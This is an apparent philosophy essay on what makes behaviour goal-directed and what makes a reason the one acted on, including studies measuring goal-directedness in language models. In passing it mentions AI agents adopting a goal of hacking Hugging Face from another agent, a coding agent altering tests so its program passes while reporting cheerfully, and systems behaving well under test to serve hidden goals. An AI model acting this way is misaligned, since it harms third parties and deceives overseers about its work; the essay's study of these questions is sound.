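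They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which now have successors. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

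The measure also distinguished goal-directedness from success. No model planned and built the towers perfectly, but two scored very high for goal-directedness because they built as well as their separate tests had predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building alone but did no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order on another test, in which a tower kept collapsing and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

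The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short tests. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also takes the goal from the prompt, but Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be making a half-hearted attempt to build a tall tower or a full effort to build a fairly tall one quickly, and it gets the same score either way. So researchers can use the method to measure how far a model pursues a goal they have already picked out, but not to find out what the model's goal is.

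### A useless key

The question has become more practical since then. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person who runs it asks what the agent was trying to do. It rejects the old reply that the goal belongs only to the human operator. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from another AI agent. The paper finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for such systems but still asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to make them measurable.

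In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a complete map of a grid maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. But when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, its performance did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal and the walls rather than to a familiar layout.

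Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of its trips, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress the association.

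An observer who assumed that the model wanted only to reach the goal square would predict nearly all its moves in the grid without a door, since it chose one of the best moves 97 per cent of the time and nearly always arrived. Its few errors tended to be detours towards keys. We might attribute these to a weak second goal of collecting keys or to a bad habit, and the detours alone do not favour either description. To choose between them, we might tell the model that keys are worthless in this game and see whether the detours stop, much as experimenters spoil a rat's food to see whether it keeps seeking it.

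*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another behavioural test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026. The test rates how well a system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to divert it. The lowest rating is for systems with "no goal representation" whose behaviour is purely reactive. But the test can't show that a system lacks a goal representation. AlphaGo's network is purely reactive and still pursues a win steadily, and a system that anyone can divert may still represent each new goal until it is diverted again.

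### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective, partly because we can always describe a goal in more detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to have it, and it may or may not accept mozzarella instead. We can add another condition to any goal specified by a list of conditions, and the mouse's behaviour so far will usually fit both the original goal and the more detailed one.

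We can answer some of these questions by experiment. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse carries on, it was not after that particular piece. But each experiment leaves further questions open, and MEG does not specify where to stop. MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid to a goal region beside a cliff. They widened the region from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. As the region grew, the agent's score for the goal of reaching it fell, because reaching it became easier. But when they had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed higher. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it had been optimised for.

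MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. Suppose the mouse's turns affect how well fed it is only by determining whether it reaches the cheese. Then MEG will be at least as high for reaching the cheese as for being well fed, whichever the mouse really cares about. They see this as an advantage, because we can find signs of a goal without following an agent's plans far into the future. But someone who wants to know the mouse's ultimate aim will have to break the connection, for instance by feeding the mouse before it enters the maze.

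The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly that, so a falling stone gets the top score for the goal of falling as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, and they warn that measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it produces would be uninformative. The mouse, on the other hand, may get a low score if it is looking for water and we have recorded only where the cheese is, even if it is pursuing its goal very efficiently. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a chosen set of variables provides, and that a low score does not show that there is no goal.

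### Goals that the agent cannot affect

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe three cases where pursuing a goal looks no different from moving at random. In the first, the maze contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders about is doing as well as possible. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse and cannot move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They conclude that, without some qualification, "any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside of its influence".

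The measure does not have this consequence. If every action has the same expected utility, knowing the utilities gives us no reason to expect one action more than another, so every policy in the set predicts no better than chance. The score is then zero, as MacDermott and colleagues prove in general. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but a score of zero means that the behaviour is not goal-directed at all, which seems right for the stone.

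MEG is less clearly right about a mouse that searches every corner of a maze with no cheese. This mouse behaves differently from one that wanders about, and we would like to say it is looking for cheese. MEG cannot distinguish the two as long as we calculate utilities from what is really in the maze. We would have to calculate them from what the mouse believes is there, which means attributing beliefs to it along with the goal.

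Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score for the black hole depends on how we set up the model. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero. If it also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, some routes are better than others and the score may be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that the measure of Everitt and colleagues could handle the stone and the black hole better because it allows for limited ability. But that measure is a fraction, and when the best possible performance is no better than random, its numerator and denominator are both zero, so it is undefined.

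In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice compete for the same cheese, and the second sees the first walk away from it. The first mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and to decide which, the second must consider what the first expects it to think. The causal models behind MEG do not allow such circular dependencies, and the methods that do allow them need far more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. This shows that we may be unable to calculate the best prediction, but it doesn't show that none exists. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves raise the possibility that the problem lies in the models.

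### From old situations to new ones

We want to know an agent's goal largely to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much of an agent's future behaviour we can predict from its past behaviour. They make assumptions that make prediction much easier. The observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, the AI always chooses what it expects to be best, and its expectations about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where we have observed it.

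In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is one of two kinds, and 40 per cent of patients have the first kind. We now want to use the AI with patients who take a second drug that gives everyone the first kind. They describe two sets of beliefs that the AI could have about how treatment, blood pressure and recovery are connected. Both imply exactly the results we have already seen, but they differ about what the second drug would do.

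| Expected recoveries | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first set | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the second set | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose B for the new patients if it has the first set of beliefs, and A if it has the second. We can't tell which set it has from what it has done so far.

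We can sometimes do better. In this example, the lowest possible value of the AI's preference for B over A is the proportion of patients on B who had the first kind of blood pressure and recovered, plus the proportion on A who had it and did not recover, minus 1. If this were above zero, we would know that the AI would choose B. It is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, so we don't know. Because only 40 per cent of patients had the first kind of blood pressure, the two proportions could never have added up to more than 0.8. Roughly speaking, we can rule out a choice only if the new situation resembles one that was already common. It helps to have watched the AI in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, we can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

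If an AI has learned to pursue something other than what its designers measured, and we can assume nothing about how the two are related, we cannot predict any of its choices in a new situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing language models with dogs. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so if it ignores an unattended sausage, we can infer that it hasn't noticed the sausage. We don't know what a language model wants or what it believes, so a false answer might come from a model that wants to be accurate but is misinformed, or from one that knows the truth and wants to please.

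### When two interpretations fit equally well

Dennett has different answers to these objections. When two interpretations predict different behaviour, he can say that we have not yet seen enough to choose between them. The pattern includes what the AI would choose for patients on the second drug, even if we never give them that drug, so Bellot and colleagues have found a limit on our evidence rather than on the facts. We can learn more through experiments. According to Arghal and colleagues, an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by designing new environments and testing the agent in them, provided that the agent is perfectly rational and can see everything relevant. They doubt that language models meet these conditions.

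But sometimes two interpretations may fit equally well however much behaviour we observe. For example, one might be that a mouse wants cheese and is careless at junctions, and the other that it wants cheese but slightly prefers to stay near a wall. Each mispredicts some turns, though not the same ones, and neither is more accurate overall. In "Real Patterns", Dennett accepts that there could then be no deeper fact about what the mouse really wants. He says that both patterns are real, even when they lead to different predictions.

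Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the same observation that measures of goal-directedness are not objective. They argue that since several interpretations can be equally good, such a measure shows only how a system relates to the model we use to observe it. The measure does seem to depend on the model in this way, but it does not follow that it isn't objective. How far a file shrinks depends on the compression program, yet once we have chosen a program, the result is a fact about the file that anyone can check. Similarly, once we have chosen a goal and a set of variables, it is not up to us whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69. Their argument is a stronger objection to using such a measure to find a system's *single* true goal.

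An internalist will object that one of Dennett's two mice might have a fondness for walls somewhere in its brain while the other is merely careless, even if they run through every maze identically. If that is possible, something other than behaviour determines what they want. Dennett would answer that we have no reason to call a brain state a fondness for walls if it never affects where the mouse goes. This is persuasive when the state would make no difference in any circumstances, but such cases must be very rare. More often, it would make a difference in some situation that nobody has tried. Arghal and colleagues mention a system that behaves well in tests because doing so serves some other goal. Its behaviour would eventually reveal that goal, so Dennett can agree that the system has it all along. But waiting for that behaviour could be dangerous.

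In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave an interpretationist account of what language models want. Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires are part of the best interpretation of its behaviour. This makes it fairly easy to reject some claims about chatbots, such as the claim, sometimes made because of how training begins, that a language model wants only to predict the next word. If someone types a quiz question into a chatbot, it usually answers, although in ordinary text the likeliest continuation might well be another quiz question. We therefore predict the chatbot's behaviour better by supposing that it wants to give a helpful answer, whatever its training was like.

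Whether the chatbot wants to help or wants to sound like a helpful assistant is harder to decide, because both goals lead to the same words in most conversations. A conversation also gives us little other evidence. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we cannot watch what it does to find out which statement it believes. An agent that writes and runs programs gives us more evidence, because we can also see what it does. If its program fails a test, it can repair the program or alter the test so that the program passes, and a user who reads only its cheerful report would not know which it had done.

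## What makes one goal the reason for an action

Davidson's challenge was to say, without appealing to causes, what distinguishes a reason someone merely has from the reason she acts on. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru gives the example of Amelie, who has two good reasons to travel to Chicago, meeting Carol and meeting Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Either meeting would make sense of the trip, so what makes it true that she is going to meet Carol and not Steve?

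Davidson would say that Amelie's desire to see Carol caused her to go and her desire to see Steve did not. A dissertation, *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), argues that this is incomplete. To explain why Amelie acted on one desire rather than the other, a causalist has to add that it was motivationally stronger, and non-causalists can say that too. But this may be too generous to the non-causalist, because people don't always act on the stronger of two reasons, unless "stronger" just means having more effect on what they do.

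### Purposes without causes

George Wilson suggested that "for the purpose of" could do the work that Davidson gave to "caused". Amelie's trip is for the purpose of meeting Carol. This sounds like a restatement of what we wanted to explain, but Wilson has more to say about the intention involved. According to *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, he holds that someone who acts intentionally intends *of that particular act* that it should bring something about. Amelie's desire to see Carol is general, since a visit from Carol would satisfy it just as well, and she could have the desire while travelling for some other reason. Her intention concerns this very trip. Because it already refers to the act, Wilson thinks we don't need a causal link to connect the two. (Roth complained that Wilson could explain only general facts, but an intention of this kind does at least concern a particular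 act.)

Carl Ginet similarly holds that the reason for a free action depends on an intention that accompanies the action, whether or not the intention causes it.

An intention can accompany an action without explaining it. Suppose that Amelie, already on the train to see Carol, also comes to intend that this trip will take her to Steve. If Carol cancelled, Amelie would get off at the next station. Her intention about Steve refers to this very trip, but it isn't why she left home or why she stays on the train. Wilson can exclude this intention as her reason by requiring that she consciously direct her movements at the objective. But Speaks points out that this directing can hardly be part of the intention's content, so Wilson has to leave it unanalysed.

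In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Scott Sehon also treats purposes as basic, but offers a test for them. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon relies on two principles: agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, and their goals are of value, given their circumstances and what they believe and want. To find out which goal an action served, we ask what the agent would have done if she could have achieved only one of her goals. If Amelie would have gone on the trip to meet Carol even if it kept her from seeing Steve, but would not have gone to see Steve if it kept her from meeting Carol, then she went in order to meet Carol.

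Sehon also uses the two principles to decide which creatures have purposes. He thinks we can explain a wasp's behaviour adequately by its evolutionary niche, so we need not suppose that it directs its behaviour at anything it values. A cat's behaviour is rich enough for us to say that being fed or let outside is valuable from the cat's point of view.

Sehon's test separates Amelie's two reasons, but he thinks that the counterfactuals hold because of her purpose, and that nothing more basic explains the purpose. Stoutland has a different objection, that some reasons are not goals. When he waves at a friend across the street because the friend waved first, he isn't trying to bring about anything further. He means the movement of his arm as a wave, and his reason for making it is his friend's wave. Similarly, Amelie's reason for going to see Carol might be that Carol came to see her last year,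 which isn't something the visit could achieve.

### What the agent knows and what fits her life

Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, finds two more answers in older work. Elizabeth Anscombe used "practical knowledge" to mean the knowledge people usually have, without observing themselves, of what they are doing and why. Asked what she is doing at the station, Amelie can say at once that she is going to see Carol. On Kietzmann's reading, the reason for which someone acts is the one that figures in this knowledge. Anscombe describes the knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", but Kietzmann takes her to mean mainly that it gives the action its form, making it the kind of action it is, and not that it sets Amelie's legs in motion.

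Davidson rejected the idea that we always know what we are doing intentionally. He imagined a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding. If he succeeds, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing that he is making them. Kietzmann replies, following Michael Thompson, that someone can truly say he is doing something even if his first attempt fails, as long as he can try again. The objection also seems to matter less for Davidson's own challenge, because the man knows what he is pressing hard for even if he doesn't know whether the tenth copy is legible.

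Self-deception is a more serious problem. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her, but his real motive is to appear generous, so the reason he would give is wrong. Davidson can say that the wish to appear generous caused the gift, while the wish to help only made it look reasonable.

Georg Henrik von Wright's later work allows for such cases. He held that the reason for which a person acts is the one that makes the best sense of the action, given both the person's own account of it and what we know of his character and the rest of his life. Normally these agree. When they don't, someone who knows Adrian well may be able to persuade him to accept a different explanation. Von Wright insists that Adrian would then be *creating* a new connection between his reasons and his action, by seeing facts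 that were already available in a new way, rather than discovering a hidden cause.

Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, attributes a similar view to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with a student, James Taylor, who suddenly stretched out an arm and pushed Wittgenstein in. Taylor says he was pointing at something, but perhaps he subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. To decide which explanation is right, we would ask whether a church steeple was in view, whether Taylor is truthful, and whether he had ever seemed unfriendly, rather than look for a causal process in his brain.

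This shows how we *tell* which reason someone acted on, which Queloz distinguishes from what *makes* it the reason. William Child illustrates the difference with birdsong. We can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how sustained it is, but it is a garden warbler's song because a garden warbler produced it. Queloz replies that the comparison shows only that the difference between two reasons could be causal, not that it must be.

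That seems fair, but von Wright's positive answer also has a difficulty. If Adrian and his friends create the connection between his motive and his gift by agreeing on it, it is hard to see what he was deceiving himself about beforehand. It would be more natural to say that the wider facts about Adrian already made vanity his reason, whether or not he ever admits it. But the known facts may sometimes fit two reasons equally well. Amelie may be equally fond of Carol and Steve, have visited each many times, and tell nobody why she is going. Von Wright could say that there is then no fact about which of them she is going to see. Or he could include facts about what she would do if Carol cancelled, which would bring his answer close to Sehon's.

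### Actions as parts of larger actions

Someone cracking eggs may explain why by saying that she is making omelettes. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts builds a theory on answers like this, which explain an action by a larger activity it is part of. On this theory, Amelie's journey is part of visiting Carol and not part of visiting Steve.

Fritts compares this with other explanations that work by describing a structure. Two ice-cream sellers on a beach may end up side by side in the middle because, given how the customers are spread out, neither could gain by moving. We can understand this without knowing the steps that led them there. In an action, the structure consists of a larger activity, a smaller action, and the fact that the smaller action is a means to the larger activity.

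The larger activity need not succeed. Fritts imagines that Anaya sets out to build a house but ends up with something more like a large wooden crate. Even so, she was building a house while she worked.

Fritts describes a shopper who buys eggs while engaged in three activities that require them: making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and writing a philosophy paper that will involve an experiment with eggs. To explain why the purchase is part of making omelettes and not the other two, Fritts appeals to what the shopper would do if her circumstances changed. For instance, if her partner phoned to say he no longer wanted omelettes, she might put the eggs back. Sehon relies on much the same counterfactuals, although Fritts doesn't accept his view that purposes are irreducible.

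Sarah Paul objects that we still need to know what makes such counterfactuals true, and she thinks causal processes do. Fritts replies that the best-known theories of counterfactuals don't rely on causal laws. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, for example, "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the possible world most like ours in which A holds. But this seems to explain what it means to say that the shopper would put the eggs back, when Paul's question is what about the shopper makes it true.

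Counterfactuals can also give the wrong result when someone has a backup reason. In an example of Capraru's, a man goes to the supermarket because avocados are on sale. He is also running out of yoghurt, but he never thinks about it. If the sale had been cancelled, he would have checked his list, noticed he needed yoghurt and gone anyway. Because he would have gone without the sale, a counterfactual test wrongly rules it out as his reason, even though it was his only one. Sehon's test has trouble here too, since the man would probably have gone for either item alone.

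We can still separate the two reasons by considering what else he would do. Once he has avocados in his basket, he may well go home without yoghurt. If the avocados have sold out, he will ask when the shop expects more. This suggests that the avocados were his reason, so the example refutes a simple version of the test but not the general approach. It doesn't favour causalism either, because theories that define *causation* by counterfactuals have the same difficulty with backup causes.

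### Wright and Stout on Amelie's trip

Amelie's trip tends to bring about a meeting with Carol and also one with Steve. On Wright's formula, she goes for the sake of meeting Carol if the trip occurs because it tends to bring about the meeting with Carol, and not because it tends to bring about the one with Steve. This separates the two reasons, but it uses a causal "because", so it does not answer Davidson's challenge in its original form. Davidson's own answer cites a desire and a belief, whereas Wright's formula cites the fact that the trip serves an end.

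The same train gives Amelie's trip both tendencies, and the formula doesn't explain how one could affect what she does while the other has no effect. The obvious suggestion is that she had Carol in mind when she planned the trip, and a causalist will say that her state of mind then separates the two reasons. Wright could answer, as in the case of the woman with the map, that her planning is only how the trip's tendency to lead to Carol came to affect her.

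Stout's more specific theory is that Amelie's actions result from a process that adapts to whatever would get her to Carol. If Carol were in Detroit, the process would take Amelie to Detroit, and if the trains weren't running, she would look for a bus. Moving Steve would not change what she does. Seeing Steve might be just as worthwhile as seeing Carol, so the value of the two meetings can't determine which one is her goal. Her goal is to see Carol because the process works in the way described by reasoning about how to reach Carol, not Steve. Stout's theory supports the same counterfactuals as Sehon's, and it also answers Paul, since the process makes those counterfactuals true.

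### Martians and coincidences

Following Davidson, Alfred Mele asks non-causalists who say that purposes are basic what makes an action directed at one objective rather than another, if not the causal role of the agent's attitudes. He also offers a case meant to show that Sehon's conditions are not sufficient. A man named Norm intends to climb a ladder. Without his knowledge, Martians shut down the parts of his brain that would move his limbs and move his body up the ladder as he had planned. It seems to Norm that he is climbing as usual, but Mele thinks he is not acting at all. Yet his movements are appropriate to his goal, and if the Martians would have followed a different plan just as faithfully, Sehon's counterfactuals seem to hold too.

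One could reply that the Martians might lose interest halfway up, so the movements don't depend on Norm's goals as reliably as they seem to. If the Martians could be counted on to carry out whatever he planned, they would begin to look like an unusual kind of artificial limb. Norm's intention does cause his body to move, by way of the Martians, so causalists also have to explain why this is the wrong way, as with other deviant causal chains.

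Capraru's own argument for causalism concerns our behaviour in general, though he accepts that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have plausible answers to Davidson about single actions. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than by guessing. If reasons have no causal influence on actions, this looks like a huge coincidence.

Wilson holds that it is a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective in view will not even try to act. Capraru replies that this covers only half of what needs explaining, because it is also true that a person would probably have done something else if she had had a strong enough reason to. He adds that our rationality does not look like a fundamental fact, since it comes and goes. He imagines sleeping badly and then eating a whole meringue pie he had meant to share with his guests. The next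 day, after he has slept, he eats sensibly again, and the sleep helps to explain why.

Sehon accepts that every rational action has a causal story behind it, but he doubts that these stories have anything physical in common. He therefore leaves the general fit between behaviour and rational principles unexplained, and admits that a theory that explained it would be better, other things being equal. Capraru replies that cases of natural selection needn't have a common description in physics either, yet natural selection explains why so many traits suit the organisms that have them. Cognitive science might similarly explain why so many actions suit people's reasons.

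A non-causalist might say instead that our intentions cause our actions, and that we form our intentions "in the light of" our reasons. Capraru asks what "in the light of" means here. If it means that reasons causally influence our intentions, then reasons cause actions after all, by way of intentions. He allows that some unknown factor could cause both the reasons and the actions, but until someone finds it, the simpler explanation is that reasons make a difference to what we do.

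This is a strong argument against anyone who denies that having reasons has any causal influence on action. It is weaker against Wilson, who, as Capraru notes, suggested that reasons might be causes. Wilson mainly denied that causation is part of what we *mean* when we say that someone acted for a reason, and Capraru takes no position on that.

Capraru also argues that causation is what makes something the reason for an action. If the reason someone acts on is always a cause, then any non-causal feature that supposedly makes it the reason must always accompany causation, and we would need to explain why. But the two may go together because one requires the other. Signing a cheque by hand requires moving the pen, but moving the pen is not enough to make the mark a signature. Similarly, Amelie's wish to see Carol might have to cause her trip for the trip to be directed at Carol, even if being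 directed at Carol involves more than being caused by that wish.

The coincidence argument has little force against Wright and Stout. They hold that behaviour occurs because it serves an end, so they expect behaviour and ends to match. Capraru's comparison with natural selection is an explanation of the kind Wright had in mind. Stout's theory can also explain why our actions fit our *beliefs and desires* so well, even if a fact about the world explains those actions. He says that to believe something is for one's process of acting to work on that assumption, so the fit is no coincidence on his theory. Wright's formula alone does not explain the fit.

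### Ashwin's lilies

Butterfill contrasts Mentalists, such as Davidson, with Teleologists, such as Stout. To illustrate the contrast, he gives the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Sarah may like lilies, or she may simply appreciate being given flowers. Either fact would justify buying them. Suppose Ashwin's reason is that she likes lilies.

Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up, and his reason is that she likes lilies. A Mentalist says this is his reason because he acts on the belief that she likes them. A Teleologist says it is his reason because Sarah's liking lilies is a condition for his action to succeed in the normal way. For Millikan, the condition helps to explain why earlier actions of this kind cheered people up. For Stout, it is part of what makes the action suited to its purpose. If Sarah dislikes lilies but cheers up because someone has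 bought her flowers, Ashwin achieves his purpose by luck and not in the normal way.

Each theorist can then derive the other's starting point. The Teleologist can say that Ashwin counts as believing that Sarah likes lilies because his action depends on her liking them for its normal success. The Mentalist can say that her liking lilies is a condition for normal success because he believes that she likes them. They may therefore name the same reason in every case and disagree only about which fact explains the other.

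Butterfill nevertheless thinks each is right about a different kind of action. He points out that we sometimes act effectively without knowing why our action should work. For example, Ayesha kisses Tom to console him, and is surprised to find she can't say whether he is consoled by the softness of her lips or by the solidarity a kiss shows. He thinks the Teleologist's account fits her kiss.

The Mentalist's kind of action requires more than acting on a belief. Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him, and he can't help favouring her because he believes she is wealthy. But he also thinks that favouritism doesn't impress wealthy people. His belief about her wealth leads him to favour her, but her wealth isn't his reason for doing so. Butterfill concludes that a state of mind can determine someone's reason only if he sees how its content could justify what he does.

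Butterfill offers a counterexample to each account to show that neither covers everything. He cites the rats in the devaluation tests against the Mentalist. His counterexample to the Teleologist is an imagined case in which Tom, driving Ayesha, overtakes recklessly to impress her, while knowing that bad driving won't. Butterfill says a Teleologist can't count Tom's overtaking as purposive, because there are no normal conditions under which it would succeed.

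The rats are a better counterexample than Tom, because a Teleologist could explain Tom's case. She could say that daring displays have often impressed people, and that Tom's overtaking comes from a process that relies on this but fails with Ayesha. She would still have to account for Tom's knowing that bad driving won't impress Ayesha, but she could point to other things he does on that assumption, such as advising a friend not to try it.

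Experiments could give us some evidence about whether there are two kinds of action. Once Ayesha realises that the solidarity consoles Tom, she may be able to console him without kissing him, for example by keeping him company. If knowing her reason changed only what she *said* about her actions, we would have little cause to put them in a separate category. But a Teleologist can allow that it changes more than what she says, because a process that has acquired new information will respond to more of the circumstances.

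Other counterfactuals could count against Anscombe's answer. Suppose that Amelie sincerely says she is going to see Carol, and that this fits everything her friends know about her. But if she had lost all interest in Carol the day before, she would have packed the same clothes, caught the same train and gone straight to Steve's flat. If she had lost interest in Steve instead, she would have stayed at home. That would be good evidence that she was going to see Steve. Anscombe's answer, taken alone, would give the wrong result, and von Wright could give the right one only by counting these facts as part of Amelie's story. Davidson, Sehon and Stout could all accept that she was going to see Steve, so the evidence would not help us choose between their three answers.

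Part of the remaining disagreement depends on how we use the word "cause". If an event's causes are whatever it counterfactually depends on, Fritts's explanations are already close to being causal. Fritts replies that Davidson's followers usually mean something that *produces* the action. Queloz suggests a compromise in which reasons are not causes, but explanations that cite them are still causal. We can explain a car crash causally by saying that the driver was drunk, even if we don't know which event set it off. Similarly, Amelie's wanting to see Carol could explain her trip without being an event that set it off.

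But the Mentalist and the Teleologist would still disagree even if they agreed about causes. Suppose the florist has run out of lilies. We can learn something about Ashwin's reason by seeing whether he tries another shop or buys tulips. If he tries another shop, both theorists can take this as a sign that he was relying on Sarah's liking lilies. The Mentalist will say that he goes there because he believes she likes them, while the Teleologist will say that his readiness to go there is part of what it is for him to have that belief.

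## Mistaken beliefs and goals that are never reached

Ashwin's purchase fits Stout's theory well because Sarah really likes lilies, so there is a fact for his action to depend on. Often there is no such fact. A mouse runs to the corner where it found cheese yesterday, but someone has since taken the cheese away. A man digs up a beach to find pirate treasure that never existed. We can easily say what each is after, yet no fact about the cheese or the treasure favours what they do. Davidson can say that the man wants the treasure and believes it is under the beach, since a belief can make someone dig whether or not it is true. Explaining the digging without mentioning mental states seems harder.

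Several things can go wrong when an agent pursues a goal, and a theory may cope with some of them and not others.

1. The object may be absent, like the cheese and the treasure. (The cheese was at least there yesterday.)
2. The goal may be impossible. Thomas Hobbes spent more than twenty years defending his claims to have squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can.
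3. The means may be useless. A gambler blows on his dice in order to roll a six. He may well roll one, but not because he blew.
4. A sensible attempt at a possible goal may fail, as when a falcon dives at a pigeon and misses.

### Scheffler's criticism

Israel Scheffler raised the problem in 1963 against Braithwaite's account of goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. Nissen, whom Tugby quotes, calls such accounts "trial and success" theories because they identify goals from past successes and leave out behaviour that never reaches its goal. The falcon's miss is not much of a problem for them, since falcons often do catch pigeons. But nobody has ever dug up this treasure or squared a circle, so there are no past successes from which to identify those goals.

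Scheffler saw that if Braithwaite stopped requiring behaviour to reach its goal, he would have no way to choose among the many goals that fit the behaviour. We might say that Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole is after a mouse because it would chase one if one appeared. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there to get cream.

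The cat might also be after a mouse and yet not chase one that appeared. In Tugby's example, its owner would offer it some salmon just then, and it would lose interest in the mouse. We could say that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way, but this is trivially true if "getting in the way" covers anything that stops the cat from catching it.

It is better to test what the crouching depends on than what else might tempt the cat. If the cat watches us block the hole, it will probably leave, but emptying the cream jug in the kitchen will make no difference. We can find out what the man on the beach is after in a similar way. If we show him a letter that places the treasure on the next island, he will look for a boat. Because there is no treasure to move, we can change only his evidence, so we learn what he is after from how he responds to information.

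### What behaviour of that kind usually achieves

Running to the corner no longer tends to bring the mouse cheese, so it seems to fail the first condition of Wright's formula. Wright can reply that this *type* of behaviour still meets the condition, because going back to places where there was food often leads to food. Millikan can point out that earlier runs to this corner led to cheese.

Both can also explain the falcon's miss, since such dives often succeed. They can even handle a case from Douglas Ehring, which Tugby describes, in which a bird of prey regularly wounds its prey without killing it. Judging by its own attacks, this bird seems to aim to wound, but similar attacks by other birds kill, and that helps explain why birds of its kind attack.

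The gambler's case is more difficult. Perhaps he once rolled a six just after blowing on the dice, but the blowing didn't cause the six. Wright could say that repeating whatever came before a success tends to bring more success. That may be true, but this type of behaviour has no special connection with dice or sixes.

The treasure hunter raises a similar problem. Suppose he is digging where an old map has a cross. People may dig at crosses on maps because doing so tends to turn up whatever the map-maker marked. But that tendency makes treasure his goal, rather than a buried well, only because the cross *stands for* treasure. The explanation still relies on a representation, although this one is on paper. If he had no map and was relying on his memory of a story, the representation would be in his head.

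Nissen objects that Wright cannot account for "unrequired" behaviour directed at impossible goals. Wright might say that Hobbes draws a circle because squaring one requires it, even though nothing will bring that goal about. But Hobbes also invented constructions that his goal did not require and that nobody had tried before. We could describe these as attempts to solve a problem by drawing figures, which often works, but the same description fits someone trying to bisect an angle. A broader description of what Hobbes did makes it easier to find a real tendency to succeed, but harder to say which goal he had.

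Impossible goals are less of a problem with animals. A cat that pounces on a spot of light from a torch can't catch it, but we can say that the cat is after prey, and that there is none, instead of saying that it is trying to catch the spot. We can say this because pouncing on small moving things tends to catch prey. We can't redescribe Hobbes's goal in this way, because he said exactly what he was trying to do and argued with the mathematicians who told him he had failed.

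### What the evidence made reasonable

Those who explain actions by facts can often cite facts about the evidence. There was cheese in the corner yesterday, which is a good reason to look there today. The map has a cross on it and may have been accurate about everything else, which could make it reasonable to dig even though there is no treasure.

But the evidence may not support the action either. If the man misread the map and the cross is really on another beach, the map gives him no reason to dig here. We could say instead that the cross *seemed to him* to be on this beach, but that is a fact about his state of mind.

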